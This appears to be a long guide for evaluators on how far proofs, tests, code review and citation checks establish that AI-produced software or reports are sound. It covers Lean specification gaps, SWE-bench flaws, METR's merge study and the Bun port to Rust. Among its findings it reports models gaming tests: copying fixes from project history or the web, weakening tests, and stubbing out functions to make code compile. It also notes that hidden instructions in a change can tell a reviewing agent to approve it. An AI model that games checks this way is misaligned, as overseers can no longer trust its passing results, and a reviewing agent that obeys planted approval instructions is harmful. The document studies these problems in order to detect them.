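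Tom's Hardware goes too far in concluding that Signal is safe. The proof covers only the encryption library, and the app around it could still show a message to the wrong person. The proof also relies on a formal description of the phone's processor and of how programs run on Linux. If that description differs from the real processor, the theorem is still true of the described processor, but it doesn't guarantee what the phone will do.

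The agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. Because the agents chose that 1%, an evaluator would still need to check a random sample of the rest.

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so it doesn't catch errors in the specification itself. For example, a specification for an encryption program might require only that decrypting an encrypted message gives back the original. A program that leaves every message unencrypted meets this requirement, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. More computing power or a better kernel wouldn't help, because the theorem is true.

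The evaluator can look for such gaps before anyone starts the proof by trying to think of a bad program that satisfies the specification, or by asking an AI system to write one. If either finds one, she adds the missing requirement, in this case that someone without the key learns nothing about the message. That requirement is much harder to state exactly, which is one reason specifications tend to leave out what users care about most. Even a careful specification covers only the situations its author thought of, and Metz notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use an application.

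### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis criticised formal proof, arguing that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, discussing it and using the result. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes their prediction that for almost all theorems a formal deduction will never take place. His own case studies suggest that it is often practical for authors to include computer-checked proofs. According to *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, many people now formalise theorems with AI in much less time than they would need to understand the ordinary proofs. The 1979 prediction looks wrong for new theorems, since the labour that made formalisation impractical is disappearing.

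DeMillo and Lipton returned to the subject in November 2026 with *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that AI has only sped up an approach that had already failed, and that it will produce huge numbers of proofs nobody reads. They don't want to ban Lean proofs, which they compare to long, boring calculations.

Their objection about specifications is that a machine can check a proof only against the formal statement it receives. DeMillo's blog collects cases in which a system satisfies the formal requirement but misses its purpose, and Left to Solve is his largest example. The objection is weak for Alpöge's proof, because other people had written and published the statement beforehand. It is much stronger for thousands of obscure problems that few specialists have time to read.

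The *regress* objection is that the checker is also a program, so someone has to check the checker, and then whatever checked that. According to Mint, con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, though ENTER.CO credits nanoda with such a proof instead of con-ron. These proofs move the regress back a step without ending it, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean can't prove its own consistency. A proof that a checker never accepts a falsehood therefore has to assume something more.

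Human referees face the same regress and miss far more errors than a kernel does. Independent kernels can be useful without being perfect, because a false proof gets through only if all of them accept it. On 23 November, DeMillo published a blog post titled "The Riemann Hypothesis Drop is Invalid". If he means that the logic is invalid, the fault would have to be in the one-line statement and its definitions, or in every kernel that accepted the proof. If he means that mathematicians haven't yet examined and understood the argument, he is right, but running more kernels can't change that.

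He also sees a precedent in SIFT, a 1980s NASA project. By his account, an independent review found that its backers had proved less than they said they had verified, and the US defence research agency DARPA then stopped funding formal verification. Today's verifiers can point to public files that anyone can recheck, which makes it harder to exaggerate what a proof covers, at least to readers who know how to read the statement being proved.

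The objection about usefulness is the hardest to answer with better software. *The Industrialization of Noise* treats human attention as the scarce resource in mathematics, and Lean's acceptance of 2,616 solutions doesn't give anyone time to read them. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) makes the related point that Lean scripts don't convey any purpose. A prose paper usually tells its readers which step is new and what else it might be good for. An evaluator who needs that information should ask for an explanation along with the Lean file and budget for an expert to read the explanation, because the kernel has checked only the file.

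## Testing a large software change: what a pass establishes

Most software has no formal specification, so people check a change by running tests. A test runs part of the program on one input and compares the result with the answer the test's author expects. A large project may have tens of thousands of tests, together called its *test suite*, and a computer can run them all while the evaluator does something else. If they all pass, she knows that the program gives the expected answers on those inputs.

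### What a test suite samples

Suppose a web shop ships orders of €50 or more for free and charges €5 for smaller ones. Express delivery costs €10 extra.

```
def shipping(total, express):
    if total >= 50:
        cost = 0
    else:
        cost = 5
    if express:
        cost = cost + 10
    return cost
```

The programmer writes three tests, which check that shipping costs €5 for a €20 order, nothing for an €80 order and €15 for a €20 express order. All three pass, but the function could receive millions of different orders, and the tests check only three of them.

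The rule of three doesn't apply to this spot check, because the programmer chose the inputs. Programmers tend to test the cases they had in mind while writing the code, and they probably got those right. Even 3,000 passing tests wouldn't show that fewer than one order in 1,000 goes wrong. If an AI system writes both the code and the tests, a misreading of the request can end up in both.

An evaluator can bound a function's error rate by testing it on inputs drawn at random from actual use. If she replays 3,000 random orders from last month and every charge is right, she can be 95% confident that the function is wrong on at most 0.1% of such orders. Someone has to work out the right charge for each one. The bound is also weak evidence of how the function will handle next month's sale, and no evidence of how it will handle attackers, who search for the rare inputs that make a program fail.

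### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also fail a change that is correct. The best measurements of this come from AI coding benchmarks that are graded only by tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report or feature request, along with the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Some of these tests check that the project's other features still work.

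OpenAI's staff suspected that some failures were the tests' fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of those, the tests demanded details that the task never mentioned. One task was to make pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives its function another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked features that the task didn't describe. One task for the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three.

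The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a model kept failing. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and the full share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the share lower, at 5% to 10%.

Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the task description, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Passing such a test suggests that the model saw the answer during training.

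OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

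Most of the broken tasks have tests that reject correct work. The rest have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The agents put 4.1% of all tasks in this second group and the engineers put 9.4%, which was their largest disagreement. Overly lenient tests are harder to find because they produce no failure to investigate.

### Tests that accept work a maintainer would refuse

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often changes that pass tests are good enough to use. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging adds it to the project.) METR recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models for up to 95 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's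 tests and 31 had failed. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change, though they could sometimes have guessed.

To see how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a 34% merge rate became 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

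The adjustment is based on only 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The model in the example would be at 63% if the human rate were 54%, and at 43% if it were 80%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

The maintainers recorded a main reason for each refusal. The mildest was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other changes were refused because they broke a different part of the program. In the most serious failures, the change had bugs or didn't solve the reported problem, even though it had passed the tests for it. Newer Claude models had fewer serious failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more of their refused changes had only quality problems. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

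An evaluator who only needs a working program may not care about style, so METR also counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The models' success rate was still roughly half their pass rate on the tests. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so how strongly a pass suggests that a change is acceptable depends on the project.

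METR found only one task, of the 27 the maintainers looked at, where they would have accepted a change that failed the tests, though METR hadn't chosen these tasks at random. The models also had a harder job than human contributors because they couldn't revise a change after a maintainer commented on it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

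Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances can partly cancel out in a benchmark score, but not for someone deciding whether to merge one particular change. If that change passes and resembles the changes in METR's study, it has about an even chance of being good enough.

### Passing without doing the task

Models sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem. They may write code that returns the right answers only for the tested inputs, delete or weaken a test, or look up someone else's fix. The code-editor company Cursor had an agent audit the logs of models working on SWE-bench Pro. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had found the fix in the project's history or on the web in 63% of its successes. When Cursor hid the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

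The score fell by 14 points, although successes that relied on a found fix had accounted for about 55 points. The model could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer, or had already seen the answers in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions this way.

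An evaluator can make it harder to cheat on the tests by keeping some of them hidden and restoring the original test files before the final run. She can also block network access, search the logs for attempts to look up the solution, and try inputs that aren't in any test. A change that passes every visible test but fails many hidden ones is suspect.

### The port of Bun

Jarred Sumner relied on tests to accept a change of over a million lines. He created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in the programming language Zig. Zig programmers must write code to release memory the program no longer needs, and mistakes in doing so caused many crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he translated the 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working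 at once. The translation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices, and he estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral source.

Bun's tests suited this job unusually well because they are written in TypeScript and check what the program does, regardless of the language the program is written in. On Linux there were 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. At first, 972 test files had failures, and two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Nobody had deleted or skipped any tests, and he checked by hand that they ran.

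That last check was sensible because the agents had earlier replaced some functions with empty stand-ins when he asked them to make the code compile. He told the AI reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a paragraph-long justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

The pass was good evidence that the new version behaved like the old one in the cases the tests covered. It didn't show that either version was free of bugs. Bun's developers had already been using the same suite on the Zig version, yet by July they had fixed 128 bugs in the new version that were also in the last Zig release.

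The port had also introduced 19 known faults by 8 July, all of which the team has fixed. Sumner explains four of them.

| Fault in the Rust version | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| The compiler removed a necessary step because it was inside a debugging check | Only in release builds, when developers edited certain web pages |
| The program crashed instead of ignoring a leftover byte | Text in the UTF-16 format with an odd number of bytes |
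| A placeholder cut the limit on stored long filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272 | Very large projects |
| The program looked for colour codes in a message after filling in the names, instead of before | A package called `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr` in one command |

Each fault appeared only in a situation that the tests evidently didn't cover. If the 60,624 tests had been random samples of real use, a clean run would have been good evidence that at most about one use in 20,000 fails. But the tests were cases that programmers had thought of or bugs already reported, so the run doesn't support that estimate.

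One of the four was easy to find without running anything, because a comment beside the filename limit marked 64 as a stand-in until a later phase of the work. About three weeks after the merge, Sumner (2026), in *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog*, went through 2,327 such notes. Some were out of date, but others marked small, real bugs. An evaluator can search a change for notes like these in seconds.

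The count of 19 is a minimum. Bun 1.4 was the first release in Rust, and the release notes for Bun 1.4.1 list 202 fixed issues, including at least 14 described as new faults in 1.4.0. One caused network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less to time out too early. Version 1.4 also added many features, and the notes don't separate faults caused by the port from other faults.

Real use can reveal problems that tests miss. Prisma, a database company that runs customers' programs on Bun, found that the Zig version leaked memory under real load and that database connections didn't recover after a virtual machine had paused. The Rust version handled both problems when Prisma tried it. This is good evidence about those problems, but Prisma wasn't looking for new ones.

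### Measuring what the tests would miss

*Mutation testing* measures a test suite by deliberately adding errors to the program. A tool makes many copies of the code, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. A change is caught if at least one test fails, and the *mutation score* is the share of changes caught. Here are eight changes to the shipping function, checked with the programmer's three tests.

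| Change | First test to fail |
|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | None |
| `>=` becomes `<` | €20 order |
| `50` becomes `51` | None |
| `cost = 0` becomes `cost = 1` | €80 order |
| `cost = 5` becomes `cost = 6` | €20 order |
| `if express` becomes `if not express` | €20 order |
| `cost + 10` becomes `cost - 10` | €20 express order |
| `10` becomes `11` | €20 express order |

The tests catch six of the eight, a score of 75%. The other two charge €5 for shipping an order of exactly €50, so the programmer adds a test for that order, and the score rises to 100%.

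The mutation score is a detection rate for planted errors, and it has the same weakness as planted errors in a report. The tool makes small changes to existing code, so it can't imitate code the programmer forgot to write. If free shipping doesn't apply to islands and the programmer overlooked that rule, there is no line to change, and the suite still scores 100%. Mutation testing would have helped with Bun's filename limit. The port passed every test with a block size of 64 instead of 2,048, so the same change to the Zig code would probably have passed them too.

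The main drawback is computing time. With 10,000 changes and a suite that takes 20 minutes, running the full suite on every change takes about 139 days on one machine. Tools save time by running only the tests that reach the changed line. The evaluator can also test a random sample of 400 changes, which estimates the share the tests catch to within about five percentage points. Someone then has to review the changes that no test caught, some of which are harmless. For example, if totals are always in whole cents, `total > 49.99` means the same as `total >= 50`, so no test could tell them apart.

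### Stating a property and generating inputs

In *property-based testing*, the programmer writes down a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates thousands of inputs to find one that breaks it. For a function that sorts a list, one rule is that the output must be in order. A function that always returns an empty list obeys that rule, so the programmer adds a second rule that the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A function that obeys both rules for every list of numbers sorts correctly.

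For Bun, a useful rule would have been that reading a file as text never crashes the program. The crash on UTF-16 text happened only when a file started with a particular pair of bytes and had an odd length. About one random file in 131,000 meets both conditions, so it would take roughly 393,000 random files to have a 95% chance of producing one. A computer can try that many tiny files quickly, and if a programmer tells the tool to start every file with that pair, about five files give the same chance.

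Sumner's team now uses a similar method called *fuzzing*, which generates inputs continuously and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. The fuzzer has run Bun's parsers, which read files in various formats, 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes wouldn't detect that `oxfmt` had become `oxfmtr`, because the change caused no crash.

Generating inputs takes little effort, but writing good rules takes expert time, and the tests miss errors that don't break the rules. The random inputs also don't reflect real use, so the number of clean runs doesn't put an upper limit on how often users will meet an error. If the tool draws order totals evenly from €0 to €100,000 in cents, 10,000 tries have about a 0.1% chance of including exactly €50, but such orders may be common in the shop because customers add items to reach the minimum for free shipping.

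### Comparing with a program that already works

When an older version exists, the evaluator can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results, using the old program's output as the expected answer. For a port like Bun's, she could draw 3,000 real commands at random from users who agreed to share them. If the two versions behave the same on all of them, she can be 95% confident that they differ on at most 0.1% of such commands. She needs a copy of each user's files and a safe place to run the commands, so that the test doesn't resend real emails or charge real cards again.

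Comparing the old and new versions of a program can't find errors they share. Bun's port copied an old mistake in the code for storing filenames, and a comparison on ordinary projects wouldn't have revealed it. Deliberate improvements also show up as differences, so a person has to separate them from faults. The port fixed 128 old bugs, so this sorting could take a long time.

Another program that does the same job can serve as a partial reference. Bun aims to replace Node.js, the most widely used program of its kind, and Bun's developers run many of Node's own tests. According to the release notes for Bun 1.4, Bun passes 403 of 415 tests for handling web traffic, but only 22 of 110 for the inspector, which programmers use to find bugs. Node's developers wrote these tests without Bun in mind, so the tests are less likely to miss what Bun's developers overlooked. They still cover only what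 Node's developers thought to test. A company that depends on the inspector would learn more from its 88 failures than from the 60,624 passes.

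## Reviewing a large software change by reading it

Reading a change can reveal faults that no test covers, such as the placeholder filename limit in Bun's port. But Claude translated about 49,000 lines of Bun a day, and a reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need about four working weeks to read one day's output.

The rate of 300 lines an hour is an assumption. Project logs show when a review started and ended, but not how long the reviewer spent reading, so a reviewer can get a better estimate by timing herself on a few hundred lines.

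### Choosing what to read

Suppose an AI agent adds customer accounts and refunds to the web shop. The change has 12,000 lines in about 250 files, and the reviewer has eight hours, enough to read 2,400 lines.

| Part of the change | Lines | What she does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that a program generated | 4,500 | Regenerates them and has a computer compare the results | A few minutes |
| Logins, permissions, refunds, database changes | 1,200 | Reads every line | 4 hours |
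| Interfaces | 300 | Reads every line | 1 hour |
| The other 200 files | 6,000 | Reads 30 files drawn at random | 3 hours |

The reviewer ranks files by how likely a fault is and how much harm it would do. She puts the refund code, where a fault could pay the wrong person, ahead of the page footer, where a fault would briefly embarrass the shop. She also reads the lines that the agent deleted, because the new version won't show that a permission check was removed.

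Interfaces are the points where parts of the program meet, such as the functions that other files call and the layout of the database tables. They are short, and many other parts depend on them. Reading them also prepares the reviewer to spot faults that span two files, such as one file storing prices in cents and another reading them as euros.

If the 30 random files contain no serious fault, she can be 95% confident that at most 17 of the 200 have one. If she notices only half the faults in the code she reads, the limit rises to 36. A clean sample therefore can't show that the routine code is sound. A serious fault in the sample would suggest that the routine code is in bad shape, and she should then return the change or read the rest.

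### What reviewers catch

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) traces code review to Michael Fagan's 1976 paper on formal inspections at IBM. Those inspections took up to 3% of a project's total effort. The lighter review that replaced them has a mixed record. Bacchelli and Bird found in 2013 that reviewers' comments at Microsoft were mostly style corrections, small improvements and questions. Czerwonka and two co-authors concluded in 2015 that reviews there did not find deep logical bugs. People wrote nearly all the code when both studies were done.

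The best recent test, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), measures AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was merged. In the other half, the bug got through, and someone reported and fixed it afterwards. The AI agents reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug.

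The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Reviews cost $2.97 and took just under ten minutes on average. In February, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 47.7% of cases.

| Bugs | Human reviewers | Best agent | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by people before merging | 100% | 79.6% | 100% |
| Found only after merging | 0% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
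| All | 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% |

Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and missed, so the reviewers' 50% detection rate comes from the design and isn't a measurement. The test includes only bugs that someone eventually found, so the true rates for people and agents are probably lower. It also doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the researchers checked only whether one matched the known bug.

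The agent did worse on the bugs that people had missed, so the two miss some of the same ones. The 82.1% also holds only if people find as much when they work alongside an agent as they do alone. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found a greater number of minor issues but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

When a change was one standard deviation larger, on a logarithmic scale, the odds of catching its bug fell by about 41%, which would lower a 70% chance of detection to about 58%. Bugs visible in the changed lines were much easier to catch than those that required knowledge of the rest of the project. On 800 changes from two large private codebases, where only 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, agents scored up to 25.5% lower than on the open-source projects.

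Across the runs, agents opened the file containing the bug 95.6% of the time and commented on that file 80.2% of the time, but identified the bug only 56.2% of the time. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was meant to do. A human reviewer can be misled in the same way, so it makes sense to read the risky code and work out what it does before reading the author's explanation.

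### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Developers don't seem to have done this by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier months and with coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5, so AI may not explain the whole increase.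 The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. The load per reviewer therefore roughly doubled, and the company gave much of the work to AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
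| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The 50% figure stayed the same, but individual reviewers' work changed a lot. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company's records don't show whether an approval without comment followed an hour of careful reading or a glance.

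People still scrutinised AI-written changes. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. Waiting times at the company eventually fell because fewer changes went through a proper human review. Among those that did, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

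### Do flat reverts mean that quality held?

Developers can *revert* (undo) a change that causes trouble. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study than at the start. He and his colleagues also checked how often developers followed a change with a bug fix in the same part of the company's code. AI-written changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to be followed by a fix within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to be followed by a new feature. These developers were busier in general and did not spend an unusual share of their time on repairs.

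A revert happens only if a change is faulty, someone finds the fault, and they decide to undo the change:

revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × share of faults found so far × share of found faults that lead to a revert.

The revert rate is 1% if 4% of changes are faulty, people have found half the faults, and half of the faults found lead to reverts. It is still 1% if 8% of changes are faulty but people have found only a quarter of the faults.

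The share of faults found had probably fallen. AI-written pull requests increased most steeply after November 2025, so much of the new code was less than six months old when the study ended. Fewer people were reading code closely, which is one way to find old faults. Developers may also have reverted fewer changes and repaired the code instead, because a change is harder to undo once others have built on it. At the average developer's level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests had risen 2.6 times and pull requests of all kinds 1.8 times. Without the company's bug tracker, they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

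However, a sharp fall in quality would have been hard to miss. A broken login page brings complaints within hours, and ten months is long enough for many such failures to appear. If the earlier human reviews caught as few deep bugs as Czerwonka found at Microsoft, losing some of those reviews may also have done little harm. The flat rates are decent evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but only weak evidence about faults that take a year to surface.

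The company could settle much of this by following each month's changes for twelve months and tracing later bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. A quicker test is to draw a few hundred merged changes at random from before and after the surge, remove the dates and labels, and have the same reviewers read them all carefully.

### What 11.8% more review rounds means

Several papers repeat the finding that AI-written code takes 11.8% more rounds of review. The figure comes from *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Each conversation is a thread of comments on one block of changed code, and a "round" is one comment. Threads in which people reviewed human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so an 11.8% increase brings the average to about 1.97, or about one extra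 comment in every five threads.

People reviewed AI-written code in only 6,519 of the conversations. The AI agent joined the discussion in about two thirds of these, which accounts for some of the extra comments. In one thread, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, then said it couldn't. The count doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading or how many threads each change needed. The 9% increase in comments that He and colleagues found is similar, but they counted comments per pull request and found no increase in rounds of revision.

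Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions made by human reviewers and 16.6% of those made by AI agents. More than 95% of the agents' comments were about defects or improvements to the code. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. The answers spread knowledge of the program among the people who will maintain it.

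### Who pays for the reading

Anyone can now ask an agent for a fix to an open-source project and submit the result unread within a few minutes. A volunteer maintainer may then spend an hour finding out that the fix is wrong. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about such contributions. Most were willing to review AI-written code if the change was limited in scope, the contributor explained the reasons for it and had tested it beyond the automatic checks, and someone would answer questions and maintain the code later.

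Rahman and colleagues use the term *reviewability debt* for the explanations, tests and ownership that a contributor leaves out and the reviewer has to supply. Their evidence is a survey of what people said they would do, and respondents may be less patient when they have forty pull requests waiting. But projects have begun to write similar conditions into their rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of 118 AI policies among 1,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions, 74% require human involvement, and 51% require contributors to disclose AI use.

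The developer who starts an AI agent is often the only person to read the change it writes. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that this was true of 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while the author was the only person to examine 21.5% of human-written ones. Whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. The share of merged agent-written changes that nobody reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. In He and colleagues' company, human review became less common over the same period, so neither trend necessarily applies to all software.

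### Does AI save time once the author has checked it?

An author who uses AI has to read and correct its code before submitting it. METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), measured the total time tasks took, including this work. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in well-known projects they regularly contributed to. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%.

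On a job that takes two hours without AI, 19% is about 23 extra minutes. That total includes writing prompts, waiting, and reading and correcting the AI's code, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from checking. It also leaves out the time spent by whoever reviewed the finished change.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made their time hard to record. In an independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in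 METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated the saving at 6% overall and 25% for the developer who gained most.

The 19% slowdown therefore no longer describes current tools, but it may still be a useful warning about old codebases that their maintainers know well. At the company in He and colleagues' study, starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the increase was only 12%, which could be due to chance.

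### Should people stop reviewing?

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argued in June 2026 that people should stop reviewing most changes. He thinks agents can now do everything review is for, which he lists as finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of its code. He also argues that having agents write code and people review it can't last, because the review queue grows as agents write faster and tired reviewers start approving whatever looks right. The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company fit that prediction fairly well.

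He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. Agents would approve the rest and call in a person when they are uncertain.

His evidence on defects is thin. He presents no new measurements and relies partly on agents' rising scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether they can write a fix, not whether they can find a fault in someone else's. He cites two other papers for his claim that agents find defects about as well as people. One dates from 2022. He credits the other, *Automated code review in practice*, to two researchers in 2023, but Yang and colleagues list a 2025 paper of that title by different people. If he meant the 2025 paper, it is weak support, because although developers acted on many of the automated comments, they also complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer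 to close.

Yang and colleagues' results, published four months after his article, support his argument better than his own sources do. The best agent would miss about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers catch, but would catch nearly two thirds of those they miss. Using both would catch about ten more of every 100 known bugs than using the agent alone. If one change in five has such a bug, people would have to review about 50 changes to catch each extra one. That may be too much work for updates to a help page but worthwhile for code that handles payments.

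Monperrus accepts that an agent reviewing code may overlook the kinds of mistakes that similar agents make when writing it. He suggests specialised reviewing models for security and, more generally, requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes through. Yang and colleagues tested something close to this by pooling three reviews. Compared with a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol, pooled reviews from three different models found 1.2 percentage points more of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 3.8 points more of those found later. Pooling three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol gained slightly more, 2.4 and 4.6 points, so using different models did not remove the shared blind spots, at least in this test. Both arrangements cost more than three times as much as one review.

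Someone submitting a change can also hide instructions in it telling the reviewing agent to approve it. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved this problem, which human reviewers don't have.

It is easier to hand an agent the job of finding faults than responsibility for the changes it approves. If an agent approves a change that exposes customers' addresses, someone has to answer for it. Monperrus argues that ethical questions belong in the planning of software and in monitoring after release, and that agents can pass doubtful changes to people. But an agent that misses a privacy fault won't flag it, so the change goes through without anyone having decided to accept the risk. A team could instead name an owner for every automatically approved change, as the reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted.

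Yang and colleagues conclude that current agents should work without human review only on narrow changes that can do little harm. A team that tries this can measure the risk by having someone other than the author closely read a random sample of the automatically approved changes each quarter.

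## Checking the claims and citations of a report

A research report has no tests to run, so the evaluator has to compare its claims with outside evidence. She lists the factual claims, finds the source cited for each, and checks whether the source supports the claim and whether the claim is true. Then she looks for important facts that the report leaves out.

### Two questions about every claim

A claim in a report can be false, or it can be true but have a citation that doesn't support it. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, gives an example of each. One report said that Britain's competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024 and cited the government's page on the case, which gives the date as 3 November. Another claim, that Synopsys's purchase of Ansys was worth $35 billion, is true, but the web page cited for it never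 existed. According to *Deep FinResearch Bench*, 10% to 20% of claims fail a check against their own citations.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports it | Sound | The source is wrong, outdated or one-sided |
| The source doesn't support it | Readers can't confirm it (Ansys) | The AI system misread or invented something (Amazon) |

*CompareDR* (2026), a method for comparing research reports, has its model grader record separate verdicts on a claim and its citation. A cited page that won't open doesn't count as contradicting the claim, and finding a better source elsewhere doesn't make a bad citation acceptable. Claims without citations also need checking, and *ReportBench* (2025) checks separately whether they are true.

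The evaluator also has to choose a date as of which to judge each claim, because some claims stop being true. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. The right answer to 46% of the questions can change over time, so they gave every claim a reference date. They also decided beforehand which websites counted as evidence. Three annotators judged each claim, which cost about $7.50 per claim. Even with nine candidate pages per claim on average, the annotators could neither confirm nor refute 29% of the claims.

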